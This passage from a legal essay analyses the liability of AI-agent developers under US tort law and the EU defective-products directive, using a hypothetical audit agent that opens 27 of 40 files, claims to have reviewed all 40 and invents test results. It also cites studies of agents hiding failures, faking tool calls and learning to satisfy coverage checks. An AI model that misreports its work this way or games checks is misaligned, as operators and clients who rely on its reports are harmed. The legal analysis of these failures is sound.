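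The client can fairly reply that it never bargained with the developer and may not have known that an agent was doing the work. The usual answer is that the client bargained with the consultancy and could have demanded a higher liability cap or proof of insurance. That answer is sound when the client knows what it is buying, but much weaker when nobody has mentioned the agent. Courts have not generally made the rule depend on whether the client knew.

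The rule does not apply when a defective product injures a person or damages property other than the product itself, known as "other property". In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat with a defective hydraulic system caught fire and sank. The boat's first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts. The Supreme Court held that this equipment was other property, so the boat's later owner could recover for it in tort, although any claim for the boat itself had to rest on contract law.

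A customer database is plainly separate from an agent that reviews software. The line would be harder to draw in the Replit incident, where the agent had built the app that held the lost records. The client's main difficulty is whether data is property at all. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person could sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records, as with paper ones. A federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that computer data was not "tangible property". Neither case settles the question, because *Thyroff* concerned a different tort and *America Online* depended on the wording of an insurance policy. The client has more reason to worry about the rulings reported in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, in which courts rejected software claims as pure economic loss, for example where a crash had destroyed someone's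 work.

### The $100,000 and the $500,000

If the court treats the data as property, the $100,000 spent restoring the database is the cost of repairing other property, and the economic loss rule does not bar recovery. If the court treats the data as mere information, the client's loss is purely economic, and the rule bars the whole sum. The better argument is that the destroyed records are damaged property, because they had an owner and a replacement cost, and the intruder made them unusable.

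Even then, some states would refuse the claim. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), Michigan's highest court held that dairy farmers whose cows were harmed by a faulty milking system could sue only under contract law, because the parties to such a sale would have had that kind of harm in mind. The buyer of a security review likewise has intrusions in mind. However, the farmers were suing over a system sold for their own use, while the client bought nothing from the developer.

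The $500,000 in lost business also depends on whether a court treats the database as property. Financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property is generally recoverable along with the damage. If the database is property, the client can claim for sales it lost because the records were gone. It would still have to separate those from sales it lost because customers heard about the break-in, since those customers might have left even if the intruder had destroyed nothing. If the database is not property, the claim for the entire $500,000 fails along with the claim for the $100,000.

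If the intruder had copied the database without damaging it, the client might have lost just as much business, but its loss would have been only financial because no property was damaged. Its remaining tort claim would be negligent misrepresentation, which in some circumstances allows recovery of financial loss caused by a careless false statement.

### The European directive

European law settles whether an agent is a product and restricts more tightly which losses count. The EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on defective products (2024/2853) requires member states to make manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It applies to products first marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that member states must adopt the directive by the same date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive whose application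 to software was uncertain. A review carried out in 2027 could therefore still fall under the old rules if the agent went on sale in 2026, unless a later update substantially changed the agent.

The new directive lists software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. If one company builds an agent on another's model and that model is a defective component, both can be liable. The preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a developer could argue that a completion report is only information. But the preamble also recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and the client's complaint is about the software that produced the report. The directive does not cover services as such, so the client could not use it against the consultancy for a poor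 review.

None of this would help the client, because only natural persons can claim and the client is a company. The claim would fail even if the client were a sole trader. The directive compensates for the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring it, but only if the data "are not used for professional purposes", and a customer database is used for professional purposes. The directive therefore does not cover the $100,000. It also does not cover the resulting loss of business, because pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

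The directive is stricter about data than about other property. It excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes data used even partly for work. If a defective product destroyed a freelance designer's laptop that held both family files and invoices, the designer could claim for the laptop but not for any file used in the business. The European Union says it excludes work data to avoid the risk of too many lawsuits.

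The client would have to rely on national contract and tort law, which the directive leaves in place. *The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about expert services sold between businesses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in October 2025. The new directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions make a defect easier to prove, but they do not expand the types of loss it covers.

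A consumer could succeed on similar facts. Suppose someone asks an agent to copy 40 folders of family photographs to a new drive and then wipe the old one. The agent copies 27, reports copying all 40, attaches a fabricated comparison of the two drives and wipes the original. The claimant is a natural person and the data is private, so the developer would owe the cost of recovering the photographs if a court found the agent defective. If the owner had a free backup, there might be no material loss to compensate, and compensation for distress would depend on national law.

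The clearest case is physical injury. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to check 40 patients' records for drug allergies, and the agent opens 27 but reports that it checked them all. A patient whose record it skipped then receives penicillin and suffers a severe reaction. If the patient proves that a defect in the agent caused the injury, the directive covers the resulting medical expenses and lost income, even though only the hospital had a contract with the developer. In the United States, the economic loss rule would not bar the patient's claim, and if a court decided the agent was a service, the patient could still sue in negligence.

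## Design defect in agents that misreport

Even if a court treats the agent as a product and the destroyed database as property, the client in the audit example must still prove that the agent was defective. It can try to show either a manufacturing defect, meaning that something went wrong with the particular agent the consultancy used, or a design defect, meaning that the developer's design was bad for every customer.

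### A bad unit or a bad design

A manufacturing defect would be the easier claim, because the client would not have to show that the developer could have done better. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a leading decision on defective products, the Supreme Court of California defined such a defect as a difference from the maker's intended result or from other units of the same product line. One of the court's examples was the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation.

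A false report is hard to fit within that definition, even though the developer wanted truthful reports and the same agent might have written one on another run. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, but that randomness is part of the design. Every customer's agent has the same trained parameters and software, and the consultancy's agent had no flaw that the others lacked. The Restatement also requires a departure from the product's intended design, which is harder to show than a departure from the result the maker hoped for. The frequency of misreporting also suggests that the fault lies in the design. Every model in OverclaimBench misled after most of its incomplete reviews, a far higher rate than one bottle in ten thousand.

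Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects fits AI poorly but sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The argument works best where a developer broke its own rules, for example by training on mislabelled records it had meant to exclude. It works less well where agents misreport because training rewarded the appearance of success, since the developer chose that reward.

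Design defect is the better description of an ordinary false report, but a manufacturing defect is still possible. One of the developer's servers might run a corrupted copy of the model, so that only the customers on that server receive false reports. A client who doesn't yet know the cause can plead both kinds of defect, as the driver did in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (Supreme Court of California, 1994). A wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision, and she blamed both a poor weld and the design of the bracket and frame. The jury found a defect without specifying which kind, and awarded her $1.65 million.

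### What an ordinary user would expect

Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear and was hit by falling lumber. His experts said the loader needed outriggers, mechanical arms that steady a machine against the ground. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the design was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the defendants. The California Supreme Court reversed in *Barker* and set out two alternative tests for design defects.

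Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, either in its intended use or in another use that the maker could reasonably foresee. The client would like to use this test because the court held in *Soule* that the maker may not answer it with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits, so the jury would not hear the developer's arguments about cost.

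In the same decision, the court limited the test to cases where users' everyday experience shows that a design fell below minimum safety, as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. The court held that the test did not cover the Camaro, because ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame and suspension should behave in such a collision.

Jurors need less explanation to judge a false completion report than to judge the wheel bracket in *Soule*. They can understand without an engineer that an agent opened 27 files and reported reviewing 40. The *Soule* court also described an earlier appeal about a loading-dock plate that flew apart hours after a forklift hit it. The appeal judges thought a juror might reasonably conclude that, whatever the user had expected of the contraption, "it certainly wasn't that". Jurors could react the same way to invented test results.

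However, another appeal court doubted that an ordinary consumer would know how safe to expect the design of a commercial cotton picker to be, and an agent that reviews software is also specialist equipment. As of late 2026, many of its users have also heard that agents misreport. If users expect little of the agent, the client could lose under the consumer-expectations test, but the case would not end there, because the court held in *Barker* that a design can meet consumers' expectations and still be defective.

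The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the danger of relying only on the consumer expectations test. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her new Tesla Model X, and her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her. She argued only that the car had failed to meet ordinary expectations, and the trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it. The appeal court agreed with the judge. It reasoned that surprise alone cannot prove a defect, because almost every product injury is unexpected, and that she had not clearly identified a safety feature that ordinary drivers expect. The trial judge had remarked that she "may be right" that the car was defective, but she had abandoned the other test. According to Mondaq, plaintiffs now suing AI companies plead both tests, and the client should too.

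### A safer design at a reasonable cost

The second test, usually called risk-utility or risk-benefit, weighs a design's dangers against its advantages. The factors listed in *Barker* are the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative, and the alternative's drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

Section 2(b) of the Restatement puts the safer alternative at the centre. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and if its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, write that when they drafted this section they were putting Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence into plain words. In that formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if

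*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If the precaution removes only part of the risk, the right-hand side is the part it removes.

Under the Restatement's version of the test, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court in *Barker* reasoned that the maker holds most of the evidence on feasibility and cost. That reasoning applies strongly to agents, because the developer knows what a check costs to run and can measure how often it raises a false alarm. A claimant would have to obtain those figures through the lawsuit.

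A client anywhere in the United States would still be wise to propose a specific alternative design. Twerski and Henderson reviewed the case law state by state and found that claimants rarely, if ever, reached a jury in an ordinary design case without evidence of a feasible alternative. The main exception was for products that failed to perform their obvious function, where a court may infer the defect from the failure. They were defending their own rule, but some of the decisions they discuss support their finding. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Illinois declined to adopt section 2(b) but adopted the Restatement's list of factors for weighing risk and utility.

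Because the test is so close to negligence, the same evidence remains useful if the court decides that the agent is a service and applies negligence instead. The main difference is that under *Barker* the jury judges the product with hindsight, so a developer that took reasonable precautions can still lose. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing the large general-purpose models that agents run on.

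### Designs that would make reports more truthful

The simplest alternative is for the software that logs the agent's tool calls to print a line such as "27 of 40 files opened, no tests run" at the top of the completion report. The model cannot misstate these figures because it does not write them. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage in much the same way. In the audit example, this line would have revealed both the overclaim and the missing tests to a consultancy that read only the report.

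Counting the files an agent opened takes some engineering. Agents can delegate work to subagents, whose records are stored differently in different products, and software that overlooks those records will undercount. The larger weakness is that the count includes files the agent opened but didn't review, so an agent that read one line of each file would earn a perfect score.

A more ambitious design splits the report into separate claims, searches the transcript for the tool call that would support each one, and flags any claim that has none. If the report includes results from a security test, the transcript should contain the command that ran the test and its output. This check catches fabricated evidence directly, and it works for tasks that cannot be measured in files. But it cannot verify a conclusion. If the report describes the login code as secure, the check can confirm only that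 the agent opened the code.

Because the agent writes its report in ordinary prose, this comparison usually needs a second model to interpret the report. Before the report reaches the customer, a developer could run a checker like the judge that Smyth and colleagues used, then send the agent back to the missing files or correct the claim. The checker would need the list of opened files as well as the report. Otherwise it might accept a confident closing message as true, as the model graders that Advani studied did. OverclaimBench shows that such a checker is feasible, but it was built to score agents and does not establish how many losses a checker would prevent in commercial use.

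A checker will also raise false alarms. An agent may sensibly search all 40 files for a dangerous command and read only the files where it appears. Under the method in OverclaimBench, a searched file with no match would count as untouched, because none of its text reached the agent. Exact duplicates could also cause false alarms, because the method identifies files by lines that appear nowhere else. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm, and an operator who sees too many will start ignoring real alarms.

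Developers can instead change the model, but OpenAI's remedy of rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks has had uneven results. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 never hid its failure to download a document that did not exist, but it hid the failure in 72.5% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 62.5% when it could not open a file it had been given. The later GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. These rates might have been higher without the training, but they give the client little evidence that it would have prevented this loss. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will work while the rest of training still rewards models for appearing to finish tasks.

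In tests by Guo and colleagues, a standing instruction not to guess and to report any problem reduced concealment but did not end it. This is the easiest change to make and the one with the best before-and-after evidence. Dropping the fixed answer format had a similar effect, cutting the share of failures that GLM-4.5 hid from 87.5% to 52.5%. A developer could build the instruction into the agent and give every fixed format a space for unfinished work. However, these tests used 2025 models facing broken tools or unhelpful files, and in OverclaimBench, asking agents to explain their choice of files did not prevent misleading reports.

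If one company trained the model and another built the agent, the client has to propose a design change that the defendant can make. Only the model's developer can change the model's training. The company that built the agent can add the log count, the checker and the instruction.

### The cost calculation for the audit example

In a hypothetical example, each job carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $600,000 loss without precautions, so the expected loss is $300 per job. An automatic check costs $2 per job and removes 80% of that risk, which reduces the expected loss by $240. Under Hand's formula, the developer should have included the check because its burden, *B*, is less than the expected harm it avoids.

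An 80% reduction is optimistic, because catching the false report does not find the flaw. The agent must still review the 13 unopened files. Agents in OverclaimBench reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence had reached them. If real flaws were as easy to find, the check would have to catch about 96% of false reports to prevent 80% of the losses (0.96 × 0.832 ≈ 0.80). But the conclusion hardly depends on the 80%, because a $2 check pays for itself if it removes 1/150 of a $300 risk.

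Other assumptions matter more. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Invented assumption | Cost per job | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2 | $240 | $238 |
| Only the $100,000 for restoring the database counts | $2 | $40 | $38 |
| False alarms on 10% of jobs, $150 each to clear | $17 | $240 | $223 |
| False alarms on 50% of jobs, $600 each to clear | $302 | $240 | −$62 |
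| Agents learn to satisfy the check, which now removes 0.5% of the risk | $2 | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| The check runs on every job, but only 1 job in 200 carries the risk | $2 | $1.20 | −$0.80 |
| Operators relax, and the chance of loss rises to 1 in 1,500 | $2 | −$100 | −$102 |

Agents could learn to satisfy the check if the developer used it to score them in training. An agent might then open all 40 files, read one line of each, and get a clean coverage statement without reading the part that contains the flaw. METR's discovery of faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident suggests that some agents would also tamper with the log. A developer can reduce the problem by storing the log where the agent cannot alter it, keeping the check out of the training reward, and regularly testing the whole system on files with planted flaws, though each measure adds to the $2 cost.

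The last row is the most worrying because the check does harm there. A consultancy that used to open a few files itself may stop once every report arrives with a line confirming full coverage. If the line is sometimes wrong, or if the consultancy takes "opened" to mean "reviewed", more flaws could get through than before. The accurate wording "40 of 40 files opened" is less likely to be misread this way than "review verified".

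Most people who ask an agent to rename photographs or tidy a spreadsheet gain nothing from a coverage check, so a claimant who insisted on one for every job might be unable to show that its benefits exceed its costs. The developer can easily avoid this problem by running the check only on reviews, audits and tests, where the gain is still $238 a job.

### The developer's replies

A developer will rightly point out that no design is free of error, and the law does not demand perfection. Twerski and Henderson stress that American courts have never held a whole category of products defective when no safer version was possible. Their example is alcoholic drinks, since removing the alcohol would destroy the product for everyone. A client who argued only that agents should never misreport would be close to attacking the whole category. The client would have a stronger argument that this agent should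 have printed the number of files it opened, because the developer could have made that change and still sold the agent.

The developer may also argue that no safer design was available at the time, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. Most US courts judge a design by what the maker could have known and done when it sold the product. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the defence ends the case if the developer proves it. If a safer design was possible, the jury must still decide whether that design was reasonable and whether leaving it out made the product unsafe.

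FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that an alternative design need not have been on the market, as long as an expert testifies that the maker could reasonably have adopted it by the time of sale. Counting the opened files in a log is ordinary programming, so a defence that this design was not feasible looks weak. The defence is stronger if the proposed alternative is a second model that checks the agent's reports, particularly if the agent was sold before models could interpret such reports reliably. The date of sale may also be disputed, because a developer that runs an agent on its own servers can update it between jobs. The client would argue that the relevant version is the one that ran the security review.

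A more substantial reply is that the same model benefits many other users. If a court added up all those benefits, they could easily exceed the losses from false reports, and no popular agent would ever be defective. But the Restatement's test, as Twerski and Henderson describe it, compares the product with a safer version of the same product. Other users keep nearly all of the model's benefits when the developer adds a log count. The court should therefore weigh only the burdens the change puts on them, such as delay, false alarms or a higher price.

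Retraining the model is different because it can change how the agent behaves for everyone. A model rewarded for admitting failure might give up on difficult tasks it could have finished. General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule*, where its experts said that the Ford Mustang's bracket did not suit the Camaro's overall design and was not distinctly safer in every kind of collision. The developer could fairly demand evidence that retraining would help on balance, and the results for OpenAI's models are too mixed to provide it. The client's case is therefore much stronger if it relies on the log count and the comparison with the transcript.

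Finally, the developer might have offered the check as an option that the consultancy declined. The legal scholar Ausness observes that product liability law often allows makers to sell safety equipment separately, so that buyers can choose a less safe product. Selling it separately makes most sense where the buyer knows its own needs and bears the risk. Here the consultancy would save $2, while the client would bear most of the risk without having a choice. A court might still accept the argument for a checking model that is expensive to run, but a developer would seem to have little reason to make a one-line count of opened files optional.

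## Failure to warn that reports may be false

A developer that leaves a coverage check out of its agent may answer that it told customers to expect errors. US product law treats an inadequate warning as a defect in itself, so the client in the audit example can reply that the developer should have told them more. A better warning takes little effort to write, but it is hard to show that anyone would have acted on it.

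### What the client must prove

A developer is liable for failing to warn only if it knew of the danger or could have discovered it. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for defence lawyers, describes the duty as covering dangers "known or knowable at the time of distribution". For an agent sold in late 2026, the developers' own published admissions are strong evidence that the danger was known or knowable.

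The client must also show that the warning was inadequate. Under the Restatement, a warning is inadequate if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts generally consider how specific and prominent the warning was, whether it reached someone who could act on it, and whether it explained how to avoid the harm.

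Finally, the claim succeeds only if a better warning would have changed someone's conduct and so prevented the loss. Many states presume that people heed adequate warnings and require the maker to prove otherwise, while California courts require the claimant to prove that the warning would have been heeded. The presumption is an awkward fit for the audit example because the consultancy, not the client, would have had to act on the warning. The consultancy will probably testify that it would have done so, but it has an interest in shifting blame to the developer.

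### Three warnings in the audit example

Many AI products display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". The consultancy would see this line in every session, whether the agent had opened all 40 files or none, so the line would give it no more reason to doubt this report than last week's. The line also does not identify any particular kind of mistake. The consultancy presumably already knew that AI can make mistakes when it bought the agent, so the client would struggle to prove that a more prominent warning would have helped.

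A system card that lists false completion claims is more specific, but the developer publishes it with the model, perhaps months before the security review. A consultancy might never read it, particularly if it bought the agent from a company that had built on someone else's model. If it did, it would learn that such claims occur, but not that this report was false. The card may even hurt the developer in court, because it proves that the developer knew of the risk but does not ensure that the people who needed the warning saw it. A company that read the card and then sold an agent without passing on the finding has the same problem.

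A notice beside the report could read "13 of 40 files never opened. No tests run." The consultancy would see this while deciding whether to deliver the review, and would know what to do next. Readers are also less likely to ignore a notice that appears only when work is missing. If the notice appears only in the agent's window, it will not be included when the consultancy forwards the saved report. If the agent prints it in the document, the client may see it too, which matters if the law does not let the developer rely on the consultancy to pass on warnings.

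The three warnings also differ in how likely they were to prevent the loss, and the client must prove on the balance of probabilities that a warning would have done so. Suppose nine in ten consultancies would send the agent back after reading the notice. If the agent then found real flaws at the 83.2% rate from OverclaimBench, and the client fixed them in time, the notice would prevent about 75% of such losses (0.9 × 0.832 ≈ 0.75). If the system card led one in five consultancies to check the work, the figure would be about 17%. Both proportions are invented, but the card would have to lead more than three in five consultancies to check the work for the figure to exceed 50%.

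The notice is the same log count proposed earlier as a safer design, so the client can plead it both as a warning and as a design change. If a court accepts it only as a design change, the client can still propose a warning that the developer could have written in advance: "This agent may report reviewing files it did not open, and may invent test results. Check the transcript before relying on a review." This warning would be much more useful than the standard line if it appeared at the start of each review, although a consultancy that saw it every day might stop reading it.

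### The open-and-obvious rule

A maker generally has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or widely known. Cooks would learn nothing from a label saying that a kitchen knife is sharp, and too many such labels would distract people from the useful ones. Under the Restatement, the jury decides whether a danger was obvious if reasonable people could disagree.

The developer will argue that by late 2026 everyone knows AI makes mistakes. This is a good argument when the mistake is an ordinary factual error. For example, a consultancy that copied a wrong legal deadline from a chatbot would struggle to argue that it should have been warned to check.

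But people who know that an AI agent's answer may be wrong may still not expect it to invent a test log. The general knowledge the developer relies on would only have led a careful consultancy to ask for test results, and the agent had already supplied forged ones.

A small survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that even people who know about false reports may not recognise one. The developer's argument will get stronger as more operators learn about them, and a court may expect a security consultancy to know more than the general public. The client is in a different position because it may not know that the consultancy used an agent.

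The developer will also find it awkward to argue both that it could not have foreseen false reports and that the risk of them was too obvious to need a warning. A defendant can usually plead inconsistent defences, but a jury may not believe either.

The duty to warn may remain even when a danger is obvious. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed its safety guard. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find a warning necessary even if the danger was obvious, because users might not know that a guard existed and that they should use the grinder only with it. Similarly, a consultancy that knows agents make errors may not know that it can compare the report with a transcript, or that the developer sells an automatic check.

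### Warnings and safer designs

An adequate warning does not excuse a developer that could reasonably have removed the danger. The Restatement requires the safer design when a warning would leave a significant part of the risk, because users can be careless or distracted and some never see the warning.

The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. Its label had a picture and a warning against doing this. The court still upheld the jury's finding of a design defect, because there was evidence that the maker could have used a stronger bead, the reinforced edge that holds the tyre on the rim.

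The client's argument is similar but somewhat stronger, because the mechanic at least had the warning in front of him. A warning to check everything also leaves the consultancy to do much of the work it bought the agent to do, whereas an automatic count of opened files does not.

A warning may also fail because the product's design or advertising contradicts it. Writing about AI health tools, Lanphear observes that plaintiffs will call a disclaimer inadequate if the design invites the use it warns against, and that courts have been sceptical of misuse defences in such cases. A developer faces the same objection if it advertises an agent as able to finish jobs unattended but its terms tell operators to verify every result. Masad's remark that most engineers no longer look at the code would help a plaintiff suing Replit.

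### Failures found after sale

Developers often discover failures after release, when customers set tasks that nobody had tested. Many but not all states then require a seller to warn existing customers if a reasonable seller would do so. Under the Restatement, a reasonable seller would warn if it knows or should know of a substantial risk to people or property, it can identify and reach users who are probably unaware of the risk, those users can act on the warning, and the risk justifies the burden of warning them.

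A developer that runs an agent on its own servers meets most of the conditions for a post-sale duty to warn more easily than a toaster manufacturer does. It knows who its account holders are and can show them a message when they next log in. It can also update the agent and its warnings before the next job, so the post-sale duty matters most for work the agent has already finished.

Suppose the consultancy delivers its review in June, the developer discovers in September that the agent skips files on long reviews, and the intruder breaks in during November. Repairing the agent in September does not correct the June report. A message asking operators to recheck earlier reviews might have prevented the loss. If the developer still held the transcripts and its contracts allowed it to search them, it could have told the consultancy which reviews had unopened files. How much of this the law requires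 is uncertain, but messaging account holders is a small burden. Reaching the client directly would be harder, because the developer may not know who the client is.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known US ruling on warnings about AI output is from a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that he gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, which it said it could not open. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

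In May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and counted the company's disclosures about errors in its favour. The third ground was that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage.

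The warnings clearly helped OpenAI, but some were more specific than a general disclaimer. An account published by the think tank AEI quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Those replies are more like the notice about the 13 files than like "AI can make mistakes". Because the court relied on both kinds of warning, and on Riehl's own disbelief, the case does not establish that a general disclaimer is enough. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Fortune that "a blanket disclaimer doesn't fix everything". Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that defamation suits over AI errors would be pointless if a general disclaimer were enough.

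Walters also argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make errors. The court rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable no matter how much care the company took, which amounts to strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The client in the audit example can offer such evidence by pointing to a specific notice that the developer could have printed.

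The ruling binds no other court, and no appeal decision appears to have followed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that it rests on Georgia defamation law and US free speech principles. In a later case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge decided only that the case could continue, so Google may still win.

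### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court was much less willing to expect readers to protect themselves. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had linked the publishers to subscription traps and to unrelated, dubious companies, although none of the cited pages made that connection.

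Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not normally relieve anyone of responsibility for a false statement. Similarly, German courts do not let a newspaper publisher rely on an inside article to correct a front-page headline that makes a complete statement, because many people read only the front page. The court in the Google case added that the AI summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

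Most operators treat a completion report in the same way. The court also reasoned that Google could check its summaries against their source pages. A developer is even better placed to check an agent's report, because its own software holds the log of what the agent did.

However, the court found that the summaries gave no sign that they might be unreliable, so it did not have to decide how a visible warning would have affected liability. A developer that prints "AI can make mistakes" under every report could therefore try to argue that the ruling does not cover it. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported it on 12 June. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a court in Aachen followed the first court's reasoning in September, after Google's AI Mode attributed another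 professor's criminal conviction to a doctor and Google twice refused to correct the error.

In the Georgia and German cases, people sued over statements about themselves. In the audit example, the agent makes a false statement about its own work, and the loss comes from relying on that statement. Riehl's disbelief helped defeat Walters's claim, whereas the consultancy believed the agent's report and the client saw none of the developer's warnings. Riehl could also check the summary against the real complaint, but the test results attached to the agent's report were forged.

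The German orders are also of limited use to a client seeking $600,000. They are interim orders to stop making statements. German law does not require fault for such orders, but it generally does for damages. Neither court had to decide whether a business can recover financial loss from relying on a false report.

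## User misuse and shared fault

Whether the client in the audit example alleges a bad design or a missing warning, the developer can reply that the consultancy caused the loss by delivering a review it had not checked. If the court fully accepts this argument, the developer will pay nothing. More often, the court will divide the damages between the two companies.

### Defences based on the operator's conduct

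Misuse defeats a defect claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is misuse, but every chair maker knows that people do it. Under California's standard jury instructions, the misuse must be so extraordinary that the jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm.

A substantial modification is a change made after a product leaves its maker that makes the product dangerous. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker's employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design. Courts in many other states ask whether the maker could have foreseen the change.

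Assumption of risk applies when the claimant knew of the specific danger and voluntarily accepted it. Many states now treat it as a form of comparative fault, which divides damages by each party's share of the blame.

The client has not knowingly accepted any risk and has probably not been careless. The developer's best argument is therefore that the consultancy was the sole cause of the loss or should bear a large share of it.

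### Common accusations against operators

| Accusation | Defence | Foreseeable? | Likely effect on the client's defect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read the transcript | Comparative fault | Yes | Divides the damages |
| Gave a vague instruction | Misuse or comparative fault | Yes | Little, since vagueness does not explain a false report |
| Granted excessive permissions | Comparative fault | Usually | None unless the extra access contributed to the loss |
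| Ignored warnings | Comparative fault | Usually | Depends on how specific the warning was |
| Disabled a safeguard | Substantial modification | Depends on how easily users can do it | May defeat the design claim in some states |

A developer that sells an agent to save its customers time can easily foresee that they won't read a transcript hundreds of steps long. Failing to read it is therefore ordinary use, even if careless.

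Vague instructions are just as predictable. Mittal and colleagues describe them as unavoidable, because people delegate work in general terms and leave the agent to decide how to do it. If the consultancy had asked for "a quick look at the software", opening 27 files might have been enough. But the agent's claim that it opened 40 would still have been false, and the request could not be read as permission to invent test results.

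Permissions matter more when an agent takes a harmful action than when it misreports its work. Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI* how a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos forum and woke to find it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A spending limit might have prevented that. In the audit example, the agent needed permission to read the files, and it caused the harm by not reading them.

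A consultancy that saw "13 of 40 files never opened" and still delivered the review would deserve most of the blame. Ignoring a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would be much less serious.

The developer is most likely to defeat the design claim by arguing that the consultancy disabled a safeguard. It could rely on *Robinson* if the consultancy had rewritten the agent's software to remove a coverage check, but it should have expected a user to turn the check off in the settings after a week of false alarms. Even in New York, where the modification defence is strong, the meat-grinder case *Liriano* shows that a claim for failure to warn about removing a guard can survive that defence.

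### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

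Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy and the other group about 85%, so training evidently did not fully protect doctors from being misled by the errors.

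The radiologists had the images in front of them, and the doctors had the case descriptions. The consultancy had only the agent's report unless it opened the transcript or the software, so it would probably have found the error harder to spot.

This evidence weakens the developer's misuse defence. If trained professionals predictably follow a machine's wrong suggestions, a developer can hardly argue that a customer's belief in a false report was unforeseeable. The evidence does not excuse the consultancy, because courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and a mistake can be careless even if it is common.

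### Whether missing a forged result is careless

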